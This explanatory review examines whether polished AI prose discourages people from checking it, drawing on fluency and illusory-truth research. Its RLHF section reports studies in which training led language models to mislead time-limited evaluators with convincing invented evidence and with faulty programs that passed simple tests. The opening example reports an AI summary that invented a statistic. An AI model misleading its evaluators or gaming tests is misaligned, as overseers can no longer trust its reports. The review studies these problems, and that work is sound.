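# Polished AI Output and the Decision to Check It: Processing Fluency, Perceived Truth and Scrutiny

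## The claim and the concepts it rests on

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in and understand information. Psychologists study it because people seem to use that ease as a cue, so a sentence that is easy to read may seem familiar or true, whatever made it easy. Language models produce tidy, grammatical and confident text on almost any subject, whether or not the content is right. Some researchers now argue that this smoothness leads people to expect little benefit from checking an AI answer, and so to leave it unchecked. If these researchers are right, making the output somewhat harder to read might lead people to scrutinize it more.

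### A false figure in a good summary

In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to summarize a research paper that Illingworth had written with one co-author. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the result. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative and used poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol to learn what participants knew and thought about environmental change. It did not look at memory, and the 27% figure appeared nowhere in the paper. The summary also gave the wrong year. By Illingworth's account, it was well written, with the confident tone of an abstract, and only an author's knowledge of the paper exposed the error.

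Suppose a teacher preparing a talk on poetry in schools reads the same summary and wants a number for a slide. The teacher can open the paper and look for the 27%, which Illingworth reckons takes about two minutes, or perhaps ten with some reading around it. Or the teacher can copy the figure without checking it. According to the claim about fluency, the teacher makes the second choice because the form of the output makes it easy to process, and that ease makes the figure seem true. Because the figure seems true and the text reads smoothly, the teacher gives it little further thought. With no particular doubt in mind, the teacher expects to gain very little from opening the paper.

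So the chain runs from the form of the output to ease of processing, then to judged truth, amount of thought, the estimated benefit of checking and finally checking itself. Any link can fail. The teacher might find the summary tedious and still believe it, or find it effortless to read and still look up the number out of habit. An influence can also skip links. For example, assured wording might persuade a reader directly rather than by making the text easier to process.

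Published versions of the claim tend to merge these steps. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "Fluency Trap" and combines two arguments. The first comes from signaling theory, which holds that a signal deserves trust when it is hard to fake. Articulate prose used to take education and editing, so it was evidence of the writer's competence, but language models have removed most of that effort. In psychological terms, the cue validity of good prose has fallen, meaning that it now predicts accuracy less well. The second argument is that ease of reading itself makes readers less vigilant. Both arguments predict misplaced trust in a well-written falsehood, but through different processes. A reader can infer a competent author from good prose without any feeling of ease, and can drop that inference on learning that good prose now takes little effort to produce.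 It is less clear whether that knowledge would also affect the feeling of ease.

A still shorter version of the claim appears in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for writing systematic literature reviews. It groups fluency, responsiveness and confident, well-structured output as properties that can make users feel less need to check. All of them may have this effect, but they are different properties, and the word "fluency" is itself ambiguous.

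### Ease of processing and its kinds

Reber and Greifeneder (2017), in *Processing Fluency in Education*, define fluency as a subjective experience on a scale from ease to difficulty. Psychologists call the difficult end disfluency. On this definition, fluency depends on the reader and the reading conditions as well as the text. A specialist may easily read a paragraph that a newcomer struggles with, and both will find it harder to read late at night on a dim phone.

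The ease can come from several places:

- Perceptual fluency is ease of seeing or hearing. Black letters on white are easier to make out than pale grey ones, and a clear voice is easier to follow than a muffled one.
- Linguistic fluency is ease that comes from the language: common words, simple sentences, names a reader can pronounce. "Poetry boosts memory" reads more easily than "exposure to verse is associated with mnemonic enhancement".
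- Retrieval fluency is the ease with which something comes to mind. Asking people to recall six occasions on which they behaved assertively gives them an easy task, and asking for twelve gives them a hard one. Psychologists have used exactly this contrast to vary it.

Reber and Greifeneder also describe conceptual fluency, which depends on how well the parts of the material fit together and match what a person already knows. Coherent explanations and texts with matching illustrations are both conceptually fluent. The teacher who already believes that verse is easy to memorize would take in the false claim easily.

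Much laboratory research on fluency varies the font or contrast of the text. A chat window shows all answers in the same typeface, so if one AI answer is easier to read than another, the difference is more likely to come from language, layout and coherence. Psychologists disagree about whether ease of reading has the same effects regardless of its source, so findings about font and contrast may not fully apply to smooth prose.

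The review *Relative Processing Fluency* argues that the effects of fluency depend less on how easy something is to process than on how that ease changes or differs from what a person expected. If this holds for AI text, someone who reads chatbot answers all day might hardly notice how smooth they are, but would notice a clumsy one.

Researchers measure fluency by asking people how easy a task felt or by timing their responses. Reber and Greifeneder prefer the ratings, because response times may reflect only one stage of the process, such as detecting a word, while the feeling of ease reflects all of them.

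Research on language models uses the word "fluency" differently. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) has a language model score responses for fluency from 1 to 5, and its instructions define a fluent response as grammatical, coherent and natural to read. One criterion mentions a reader who can follow the text without slowing down, but the model assigns the score and no person reports how easy the text felt. A high score is therefore weak evidence that human readers find the response easy to read.

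### Polish, ease, confidence and length

The phrase "fluent AI prose" covers at least four properties. Polish is surface quality, meaning correct grammar, orderly layout and a finished look. Ease of processing is how easy the text feels to read. Expressed confidence is how certain the wording sounds, regardless of how likely the answer is to be right. Length is the amount of text.

Each of these can be changed with little effect on the others. For example, two small typos in the sentence "The paper found that poetry boosts memory by 27%" would make it less polished but hardly slow anyone down. Pale grey print would make it harder to read without changing the grammar. "The paper may suggest that poetry boosts memory, perhaps by 27%" is less confident but no less correct. Three paragraphs of background on memory research would add length without changing the sentence. Polish and ease of reading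 also vary separately in ordinary documents, such as an insurance contract that is polished but hard to read, or a friend's careless text message that is easy to read.

The four properties could also affect a reader in different ways. Polish may suggest a competent author. Confident wording is in effect a claim that the text is reliable, and a reader who accepts that claim is relying more on what the text says than on how it feels to read. Length may suggest thoroughness, but it also means more reading and more claims to check, which could cancel any benefit from ease. An experiment that compares a short, plain, hedged answer with a long, formatted, assured one changes several properties at once, so its result cannot show which one mattered.

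*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) draws a related distinction between plausible wording, an interface that displays citations, and the finished appearance of an interpretation. Paragraph structure, technical terms and the tone of the conclusions can make a tentative reading look settled even in a bare interface. Citations also need separate treatment because a working link both changes how trustworthy an answer looks and makes it quicker to check.

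### Thinking about an answer, believing it and checking it

Analytic thinking is slow, deliberate reasoning that can correct a first impression. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, contrasts it with intuition using an example in which drawing a red marble from one of two trays wins a prize. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Intuition favors the large tray because it has more red marbles. Working out the proportions shows that the small tray gives the better chance, 10% compared with 9%.

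*Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* points out that such a correction takes both ability and willingness. A person may be unable to work out the proportions, or may not try. De Neys also warns against equating intuition with error and deliberation with truth. An educated adult knows intuitively that nine is more than one, and people can reason at length and still reach a wrong conclusion.

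Theorists have not settled what makes people start deliberating. One proposed trigger is the feeling of rightness, the sense that one's first answer is correct. Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023), in *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, treat it as a judgment that accompanies the first answer and influences whether the person keeps thinking. Fluency could also affect whether people keep thinking. Reber and Greifeneder describe one account in which easy processing indicates that all is well and a person can carry on as usual, while difficulty suggests a problem that needs more careful thought.

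Ackerman and Morsanyi also describe a model of when people stop thinking. People compare their confidence in an answer with a target that they lower the longer they deliberate. They also have a time limit, and when they reach it they may say "I don't know" rather than give an answer they have little confidence in. They may also turn to external help.

That last option matters a great deal for AI output. The marble problem contains everything needed to solve it, but the summary of Illingworth's paper lacks what the teacher would need to discover that the 27% was invented. Nothing in the summary contradicts the number, so careful thought could at best show the teacher that its origin was unknown. Checking means any effort to find out whether an output is right, such as rereading it, redoing a calculation, opening a source or running code. Analytic thinking may lead to checking and is sometimes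 part of it, but a person can also open a source from routine, with little thought.

Belief and checking are also separate. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish skepticism (recognizing that a response may be wrong or need checking), verification, and reliance (letting the response affect a decision). They also separate attempted from successful verification, since a person may consult a source and still miss the error. The teacher might suspect that 27% is too neat but copy it anyway because the talk starts in ten minutes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the same point about whole systems, which a person may have to rely on despite having little trust in them.

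People may also check a chatbot they trust. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, questions the common assumption that more trust must mean less checking, and suggests that people may check as a matter of routine, just as a bookkeeper may add up a column twice without suspecting the first total.

The estimated value of checking links judged truth to the decision to check. It depends on how likely an error seems, how much harm the error would do and how much effort the check would take. The expected value of control theory treats mental effort in general similarly. Judged truth mainly affects how likely an error seems, and two equally convincing answers can differ enormously in the harm an error would do. *Can you trust AI?*, by Laughlin for the British consumer organization Which?, describes a September 2025 test in which researchers asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual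 allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT answered confidently and did not correct the figure. A saver who followed the advice risked breaking tax rules, which is much worse than putting a wrong number on a slide. Researchers call accepting incorrect AI output overreliance.

### How researchers could test each link

A test of one link has to vary what comes before it and measure what comes after it, while changing as little else as possible.

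| Link | What to vary | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the output to ease | Wording, layout or length, with the same facts | Ratings of ease; reading time |
| Ease to judged truth | Ease alone, for example through print contrast | Truth ratings for true and false statements |
| Ease and judged truth to amount of thought | Ease of reading a problem with a tempting wrong answer | Response time; changes from a first answer to a later one |
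| Amount of thought to estimated payoff | Time or encouragement to think | Estimates of the chance of finding an error and of what finding it is worth |
| Estimated payoff to checking | The cost of an error or the effort of a check | Sources opened, calculations redone, code run |

It is hard to observe how much someone thinks. One indication is performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three problems that each invite a quick wrong answer. Response time is another, although a delay is not always a sign of good reasoning, as the title *Slower is not always better* suggests. In the two-response method, which Ackerman and Morsanyi discuss, participants give the first answer that comes to mind and rate how right it feels, then take more time and answer again. Researchers can then see whether a weaker feeling of rightness goes with longer thought or a changed answer.

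Surveys are the cheapest way to measure checking. *Verification Without Distrust* asks people how far they agree that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. *Alignment Debt* (2025) asks whether respondents verify model outputs at all and, separately, how many sources they consult when they do. Both depend on people's accounts of their own habits. Conversation logs avoid that problem, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes that they record what users say next and mostly miss private beliefs and later decisions. For example, a user who opens the original paper in another browser tab may leave no trace in the chat. Blanchard and colleagues suggest also tracking the sources people consult and the revisions they make to an answer. They note that a researcher who records only the final decision and sees it shift has to assume that doubt or checking changed along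 the way.

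## What gives AI output its polish, and whether it is easy to read

AI answers are polished largely because developers train the models in ways that reward several kinds of surface quality. This polish does not necessarily make the text easy to read. In October 2026, two research groups reported signs that AI text is in some respects harder to read than human writing.

### From edited text to preferred answers

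Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Much of this text comes from books, news sites and encyclopedias, where editors have corrected the grammar and ordered the paragraphs, so a model that predicts it well can produce similar prose. At this stage the model just continues the text it is given, so if that text is a careless forum post, it will probably produce more careless forum text.

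A chatbot's consistently polished style comes more from later training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that can differ in this process: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how highly the reward model scores it. Training raises the score, but it makes answers more correct only to the extent that raters notice errors. It also reinforces any surface property that raters like.

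In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers gave overall quality scores to news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Another group marked specific errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Training on such scores would therefore penalize refusals more than factual errors.

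In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. They also checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers overlooked factual errors in general, and overlooked more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

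The experiment also varied the complexity of the language. Answers with long words and technical terms received slightly higher quality scores. This is some evidence against the idea that raters reward ease of reading, since simple wording should then have scored higher. But the raters may have had a good reason to prefer the complex answers, because the researchers found fewer factual errors in them.

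Hosking's team had only indirect evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the team calls this evidence preliminary.

Wen and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the same models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its reward model was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. Their approval rate was 9.4 percentage points higher after RLHF, although correctness barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

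Better form explains part of this. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing.

The results for computer programs fit the fluency account less well, because people accepted more wrong programs even though the programs were harder to read and people put in no less effort. The reward was for passing two simple tests, since a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly judged programs by running simple tests of their own. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with almost no gain in correctness. The programs became harder to read, and the faulty ones had fewer separate helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow a program relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Evaluators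 also spent 558 seconds on each program, up from 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and the programming reward only approximated human judgment, so the experiment cannot show how often commercial training has these effects. It suggests that the choice of reward matters, since models rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

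### Bold text, lists and length

Newer studies use much larger collections of votes. The French government runs an arena called compar:IA, where people compare answers from two models, mostly in French. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed these votes and found an advantage of 27% for bold text, which fell to 19% after the analysis accounted for headers, lists, emoji and code blocks. The advantage of lists fell from 16.8% to 6.6%. Because these features usually appear together, it is hard to cleanly separate their effects using these votes. Adjusting for style significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models. Models that use a lot of formatting dropped, and several more concise models moved up.

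People may vote for a formatted answer because the formatting makes it more useful, as a numbered list can for someone following a recipe. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the arena, says that the influence of style is difficult to separate from genuine preference. It also mentions that speed can add polish that a transcript does not show, since a quick reply may seem more fluent or reliable than a slow one with the same content.

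The preference for length looks weaker. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that longer responses were only slightly more likely to win. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled a test set of cases in which people rejected the longer answer, to catch reward models that favor it anyway. In each pair, the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much formatting.

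Reward models can thus exaggerate people's tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that if the answers people preferred also tended to be longer, or to contain more lists and jargon, a reward model may score those features highly even where they add nothing. A preference for length is not always an error, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore uses school mathematics problems, whose solutions can be correct whether they are brief or wordy. In this test, a length bias means that extra words alone lead the reward model to prefer a wrong solution. The paper also cites evidence that existing corrections often go too far and harm performance.

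### Features that make AI text harder to read

These pressures could make AI output easier to read in some ways and harder in others. Readers spend less time on words they can predict, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that later training makes a model's writing more predictable. It also cites earlier research that attributes the loss of variety in model output partly to raters' preference for familiar text. Jargon and padding would slow readers down. Bold type may help readers find the main point, but a vote for an answer with bold type does not show that the voter found it easier to read.

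In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) start from the widespread impression that AI text has recently become harder to follow. They counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading.

| Feature | Example | Source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the figure the summary gave" | Two noun phrases arrive before the verb that connects them |
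| Long dependency | A subject many words before its verb | The reader has to keep the subject in memory |
| Stacked nouns | "poetry workshop memory benefit" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar the talk" | The reader has to revise the word's grammatical role |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "the function swallows the error" | The reader has to reinterpret the verb |
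| Rare word combination | Two adjacent words that never occur together in a reference collection | The second word is hard to predict |

The study covered 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. In the chat setting, 12 of the models talked with a simulated user about everyday subjects such as learning the guitar or getting a dog. In the coding setting, the nine larger models fixed bugs in real software projects, and the researchers analyzed the models' replies to the project owners. All 14 models also wrote persuasive essays on school assignments.

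A model might use difficult constructions because its subject requires them. To test this, the researchers used a translation program to turn every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which roughly keeps the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. If a feature becomes rarer afterward, the model had an alternative that it did not use.

In all three settings, text from nearly all the frontier models contained more rare word combinations than retranslated versions of the same text. With few exceptions, it also contained more nouns used as verbs, more inanimate subjects with verbs for living things, and more object relatives without "that". Translation programs make most prose plainer, so some loss of unusual wording would be expected whoever wrote it. But this cannot easily explain why retranslation barely changed the frequency of rare word combinations in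 text from the Llama models and the basic Olmo model. The effect was larger in the Olmo model trained to follow instructions, and larger still in the one trained to reason, which suggests that later training is a cause. The effects were generally smaller in the essays, where the models answered a single prompt, than in long conversations.

The comparison with human writing is less secure. All nine frontier models used rare word combinations, and paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things, more often than people did. However, the researchers could compare these two measures with human text only in the essays, which were written by American students in grades 6 to 12. The students' essays scored 5 or 6 out of 6, but a professional writer might also use more unusual word combinations than a teenager. For chat, the human baseline was film and television subtitles. Most frontier models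 had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more object relatives without "that" than the subtitles, but scripted dialogue is probably simpler than a person's written answer to a question about renting or buying a home.

Models also change quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and in eight of them the uncertainty intervals did not overlap. A finding that one chatbot's answers are hard to read may therefore not apply to its next version.

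### How a reward for brevity could change the wording

Clark and colleagues propose that the cause is a newer kind of training, in which developers reward models for solving math and coding problems that a computer can check. A correct solution earns the reward even if a person couldn't follow the wording. Models can also hold only a limited amount of text at once, which may favor compressed language. Human feedback, by contrast, has tended to reward longer answers.

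They tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model that had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. They rewarded it for a correct sentence and subtracted a small amount for each token (a word or part of a word). For many events, two versions were equally correct, such as "knew that the answer was wrong" and "knew the answer was wrong". Human writers choose between them by context.

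Some runs included a second penalty for moving away from the original model's behavior. Let λ be the penalty per token, Δ the number of tokens the shorter version saves, and β the strength of the second penalty. At the theoretical optimum, training adds λΔ/β to the logarithm of the odds of producing the shorter version. With λ = 0.1, β = 0.04 and one token saved, it adds 2.5, which multiplies the odds by about 12. A model that had produced both versions equally often would then produce the shorter one about 92% of the time.

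In the experiment, the preference for shorter versions grew with the length penalty. Without the second penalty, every run with any length penalty dropped the optional "that" in more than 98% of its correct sentences. The habit spread to similar constructions outside the training task, such as "sure (that) the door was locked". It spread much less to unrelated choices. Only one of the four kinds tested shifted, toward phrases like "the old house's roof" instead of "the roof of the old house", and only without the second penalty.

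So a reward for brevity can change grammar without any instruction to write densely. The experiment does not show that this happened in Claude or GPT, whose training the researchers could not examine. No one read the texts for the study, so its evidence that such texts are hard to read comes from older experiments on the same features in other texts.

### Reading times predicted by a model

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) compared 496 news articles with AI rewrites that had nearly the same content. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 articles in its own words while keeping all the facts, but it refused four. They then estimated how long people would take to read each version, using a model they had trained on eye-tracking records from earlier studies.

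The rewrites had 2.7% fewer words on average, and their predicted total reading time was 1.2% lower (115.6 seconds, compared with 117.1). But their predicted time per word was 1.6% higher (233.4 milliseconds, compared with 229.9). The rewrites used longer and less common words and contained less repetition. The more an article shrank, the more its predicted time per word tended to rise.

Neither measure alone shows which version is easier to read. The rewrites had fewer but longer words and, by a rough calculation from the averages, about 3% more letters in total. Longer words normally take more time to read, so the higher figure per word doesn't necessarily mean that the whole article feels harder. Readers are also unlikely to notice finishing a two-minute article 1.5 seconds sooner.

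The prediction model adds uncertainty. On human texts that were not in its training data, its estimates were off by about 15 or 16 milliseconds per word, several times the difference between the two versions. Random errors largely cancel out over 496 pairs, but systematic errors would not. The model was trained only on data from people reading human-written text, so its estimates for AI text could be consistently too high or too low. Cekini and colleagues call for tests with human readers.

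Cekini's team found that words in the rewrites were more predictable from the preceding text, whereas Clark's team found that frontier models used more rare word combinations. Both findings may hold, because the teams used different measures. Cekini's team measured predictability with a language model that takes account of a long stretch of earlier text, while Clark's team measured how often sequences of two or three words occur in human writing. An unusual phrase can still be easy to predict after a paragraph that leads up to it. The tasks also differed, and rewriting a finished news article leaves less room for odd phrasing than a long conversation about code.

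### Studies that observed readers

The Danish study *RtR-AI* (Bækgaard, Beier and colleagues, 2025) recorded the eye movements of 13 people as they read both AI-generated and human-written passages. Their fixations, the brief pauses the eyes make on words, differed significantly between the two. *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable with human writing* (Brown, 2025) gives further details from interviews with the researchers, but reports 12 readers. Microsoft's Copilot had imitated the Danish authors Hans Christian Andersen, Karen Blixen and Søren Kierkegaard. Readers' pauses were shorter and more frequent with the imitations, which suggests easier reading and perhaps skimming.

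However, readers' pupils were slightly larger for the imitations of Andersen and Blixen than for the originals, which usually suggests more effort or closer attention. The imitations had shorter sentences and fewer long words, so the shorter pauses may reflect simpler language, which a human writer could also produce. With so few readers and such unusual material, the study is weak evidence of how people read a chatbot's answer to a practical question.

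In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues used a model of human eye movements to steer a language model toward easier or harder wording, then tracked native and non-native English speakers as they read the texts. The steering changed both reading times and how difficult readers found the texts. Perceived difficulty is the closer of the two measures to fluency. Bolliger (2024) is another source of direct evidence. It contains eye-tracking records from people reading machine-generated text, which researchers can use to examine how the type of text and the method of choosing each word affect reading.

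The first link therefore holds in general, since the wording of AI text can change how easy it feels to read. The evidence does not support the stronger assumption that polish usually makes AI answers easy to read. None of these studies had people rate the readability of ordinary chatbot answers and human answers to the same questions. A coding assistant's report can be grammatical, neatly formatted and confident, yet still be hard for the code's owner to follow. If the owner accepts such a report unchecked, its confident wording or finished look would explain this better than ease of reading.

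## How ease of processing comes to feel like truth

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the truth effect, and the leading explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. If so, anything else that makes a statement easier to process, such as smooth wording in an AI answer, should also make it seem truer. The evidence is strong for repetition but much weaker for other sources of ease.

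### From reading a sentence to believing it

When the teacher from the earlier example reads that poetry boosts memory by 27%, the short sentence and common words produce a faint feeling of ease. The teacher does not ask where this feeling comes from and treats it as information about the claim, which then seems right.

Psychologists disagree about why statements that are easy to process seem true. On one account, ease feels like familiarity. People vaguely sense that they have heard the claim before, and they usually trust what they have heard before. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, found some support for this. Their participants judged 65% of the statements they thought they had seen earlier to be true, compared with 46% of those they thought were new. However, the memory test came after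 the truth judgments, so some statements may have seemed familiar because participants had already accepted them. On the other account, people have learned from experience that easy statements tend to be true, so they treat ease itself as a sign of truth.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, describe another explanation, called referential theory. It holds that a statement seems true when the things it mentions are coherently linked in memory. On this account, reading "poetry boosts memory" strengthens the link between poetry and memory, so the claim seems more true the next time. Ye and colleagues consider this compatible with the fluency explanation.

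The difference matters for AI output because a chatbot's answer is usually new to its reader. Smooth wording can make a new claim easy to read, but it cannot strengthen links as an earlier reading could. Experiments that vary how easy a claim is to process, without repeating it, are therefore closer to the AI case than the much larger literature on repetition.

### The evidence on repetition

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated the truth effect in 1977. They gave college students three lists of 60 plausible statements, two weeks apart, and asked them to rate their confidence in each statement from 1 to 7. The students were unlikely to know whether the statements were true. One, for example, gave a year in which basketball became an Olympic sport. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the rest appeared only once. The average rating of the repeated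 statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the others stayed about the same.

Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) conducted a meta-analysis of 51 studies of the effect. It was about 0.4 standard deviations between people's earlier and later ratings of the same statements, and about 0.5 between repeated and new statements in the same session. The larger figure fits the argument in *Relative Processing Fluency* that ease matters most when it stands out, since a repeated statement feels especially easy next to a new one.

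Ye and colleagues analyzed 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests some small studies with weak results were never published. After correcting for this, they estimated that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

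Repetition increased belief in true and false statements to a similar degree, so it barely changes discernment, the gap between how true people rate accurate and false content. The effect was 0.41 for standard statements such as trivia but only 0.17 for news headlines. Ye and colleagues suggest the effect was smaller for headlines because researchers had not chosen them to be ambiguous and because a social media format may make people more cautious. The trivia figure may be too high for AI answers, which people read for practical reasons and often in a familiar context.

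The effect was no smaller when the second version reworded the statement without changing its meaning. A claim that a chatbot makes in its first paragraph and restates in its last might therefore seem truer because of the repetition as well as the smooth wording. This is a guess, because experiments typically present separate statements rather than continuous text.

### Print contrast and rhyme

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested ease of processing without repetition by varying the color of the print. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in highly visible blue or red, and others in less visible green, yellow or light blue. Participants judged the highly visible statements true more often than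 chance would predict, and the less visible ones about as often as chance.

The difference was small. Silva and colleagues estimate it at 0.13 standard deviations, about a third of the repetition effect in the newest meta-analysis, and they describe later results as very mixed. In 2006, Parks and Toth found no significant overall effect of how easy the print was to read. In 2008, Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke found an effect of 0.51, but they were testing whether an unexpected change matters, as when a clearly printed statement follows several faint ones.

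Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, retested that idea in two online studies, preregistering their plan for one of them. They also varied how many statements in a row appeared in the same contrast before it switched. People read the high-contrast statements faster, but neither the contrast nor an unexpected switch affected how true the statements seemed. Aktepe and Heck combined their results with those of the published studies and concluded that the contrast effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

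The print-contrast effect is thus much less well established than the repetition effect. The null result is hard to attribute to a failure to change ease of reading, because contrast did affect reading speed. Ease of seeing may have little influence on judgments of truth, which concern meaning. Repetition may also work partly through memory rather than ease, as referential theory proposes.

Rhyme is closer to AI prose because it is a property of the wording. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) compared rhyming sayings such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" with non-rhyming versions such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Participants saw only one version of each saying and judged the rhyming versions more accurate. Ease of processing could explain this, but rhyme also makes a sentence pleasing and similar to an old proverb. Any experiment on wording has a similar problem,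 because changing the words rarely affects only how easy they are to process.

### Whether knowledge protects people

Repeating a false statement can make it seem truer even to people who know the right answer. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, using statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as one that described a sari as the short plaid skirt worn by Scots. Psychologists had long assumed that this truth effect occurs only when people do not know the answer.

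Fazio's team compared two models of how people decide. In the knowledge-first model, a person searches memory and has a probability K of finding the relevant fact and answering correctly. If the search fails, the person has a probability F of answering "true" because the statement feels easy. Otherwise the person guesses, and says "true" with probability G. In the fluency-first model, ease comes before the search. It leads to the answer "true" with probability F, and only otherwise does the person search memory and, if that fails, guess. For a false statement, the probability of answering "true" is:

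- Knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]
- Fluency first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Suppose someone reading a false statement has a 90% chance of retrieving the knowledge that it is false, and a 50% chance of guessing "true" if they use neither knowledge nor fluency. Repetition raises their chance of relying on fluency, and so accepting the statement, from 10% to 20%. In the knowledge-first model, people rely on fluency only when they fail to retrieve the knowledge, so acceptance of the falsehood rises only from 5.5% to 6%. In the fluency-first model, people use their knowledge only when they don't rely on fluency, and acceptance rises from 14.5% to 24%. The fluency-first model fit the data from Fazio's team better.

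*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this conclusion. The original knowledge-first model had more unknowns than the data could determine, and it assumed that people recognize false statements as readily as true ones. With both problems corrected, the two models fit seven earlier data sets about equally well.

The paper also reports a new experiment with 198 people that included highly implausible falsehoods, for which the models make very different predictions. Repetition raised acceptance of the implausible falsehoods by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements. The knowledge-first model fit these results well, but the fluency-first model did not.

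A second experiment was less conclusive. Before each statement, 126 students read either a helpful or an irrelevant hint. For the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, for example, the helpful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful hints made answers far more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit better, but this time its predictions also differed significantly from the results.

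Firm knowledge therefore probably weakens the truth effect without removing it. This offers little protection to people who ask a chatbot about something they do not know.

### Warnings and discounting

General warnings seem to make little difference. In the studies that Ye and colleagues analyzed, the truth effect was 0.34 when researchers warned people before the first reading that some statements might be false, and 0.44 when they did not, but this difference was not reliable once the analysis accounted for other differences between the studies. Warnings just before the truth judgment also had no reliable effect (0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without). The standing notice in many chatbots that the system can make mistakes is similarly general, since it does not identify any particular sentence as doubtful.

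Asking people to judge truth at the first reading worked better. The effect was 0.10, compared with 0.47 when people only read or listened. Ye and colleagues suggest that being asked this prompts people to recall what they know, so they rely less on how easy a statement is to process. The benefit seems to fade after about two days.

Telling people that specific statements were false could even reverse the effect of repetition, so that they rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Corrective feedback and information about unreliable sources seemed to reduce this effect, whereas simple labels such as "disputed" showed no reliable benefit. But the analysis included only five results for labels and nine for feedback.

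These findings partly fit the idea of discounting, in which people correct for ease when they notice that it has an irrelevant source. In a more direct example from research on rhyme, the advantage of rhyming sayings fell considerably when researchers told participants to distinguish a saying's poetic form from its content. A general warning that some statements are false, by contrast, gives people no reason to connect the ease of a particular statement with its form.

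Some of the polish of AI output may be easy to discount in this way, such as bold type and headings, which readers can see and decide to ignore. Clear wording is harder to discount, because readers understand the claim through it and may not notice how much of the claim's appeal comes from the wording.

### A cue that people learn

Ease may also be a reasonable guide to truth. A question such as where a city is has one correct answer and many incorrect ones, and people mostly say what they believe. A person is therefore likely to hear the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. Hearing it more often makes it easier to process, which gives ease some cue validity.

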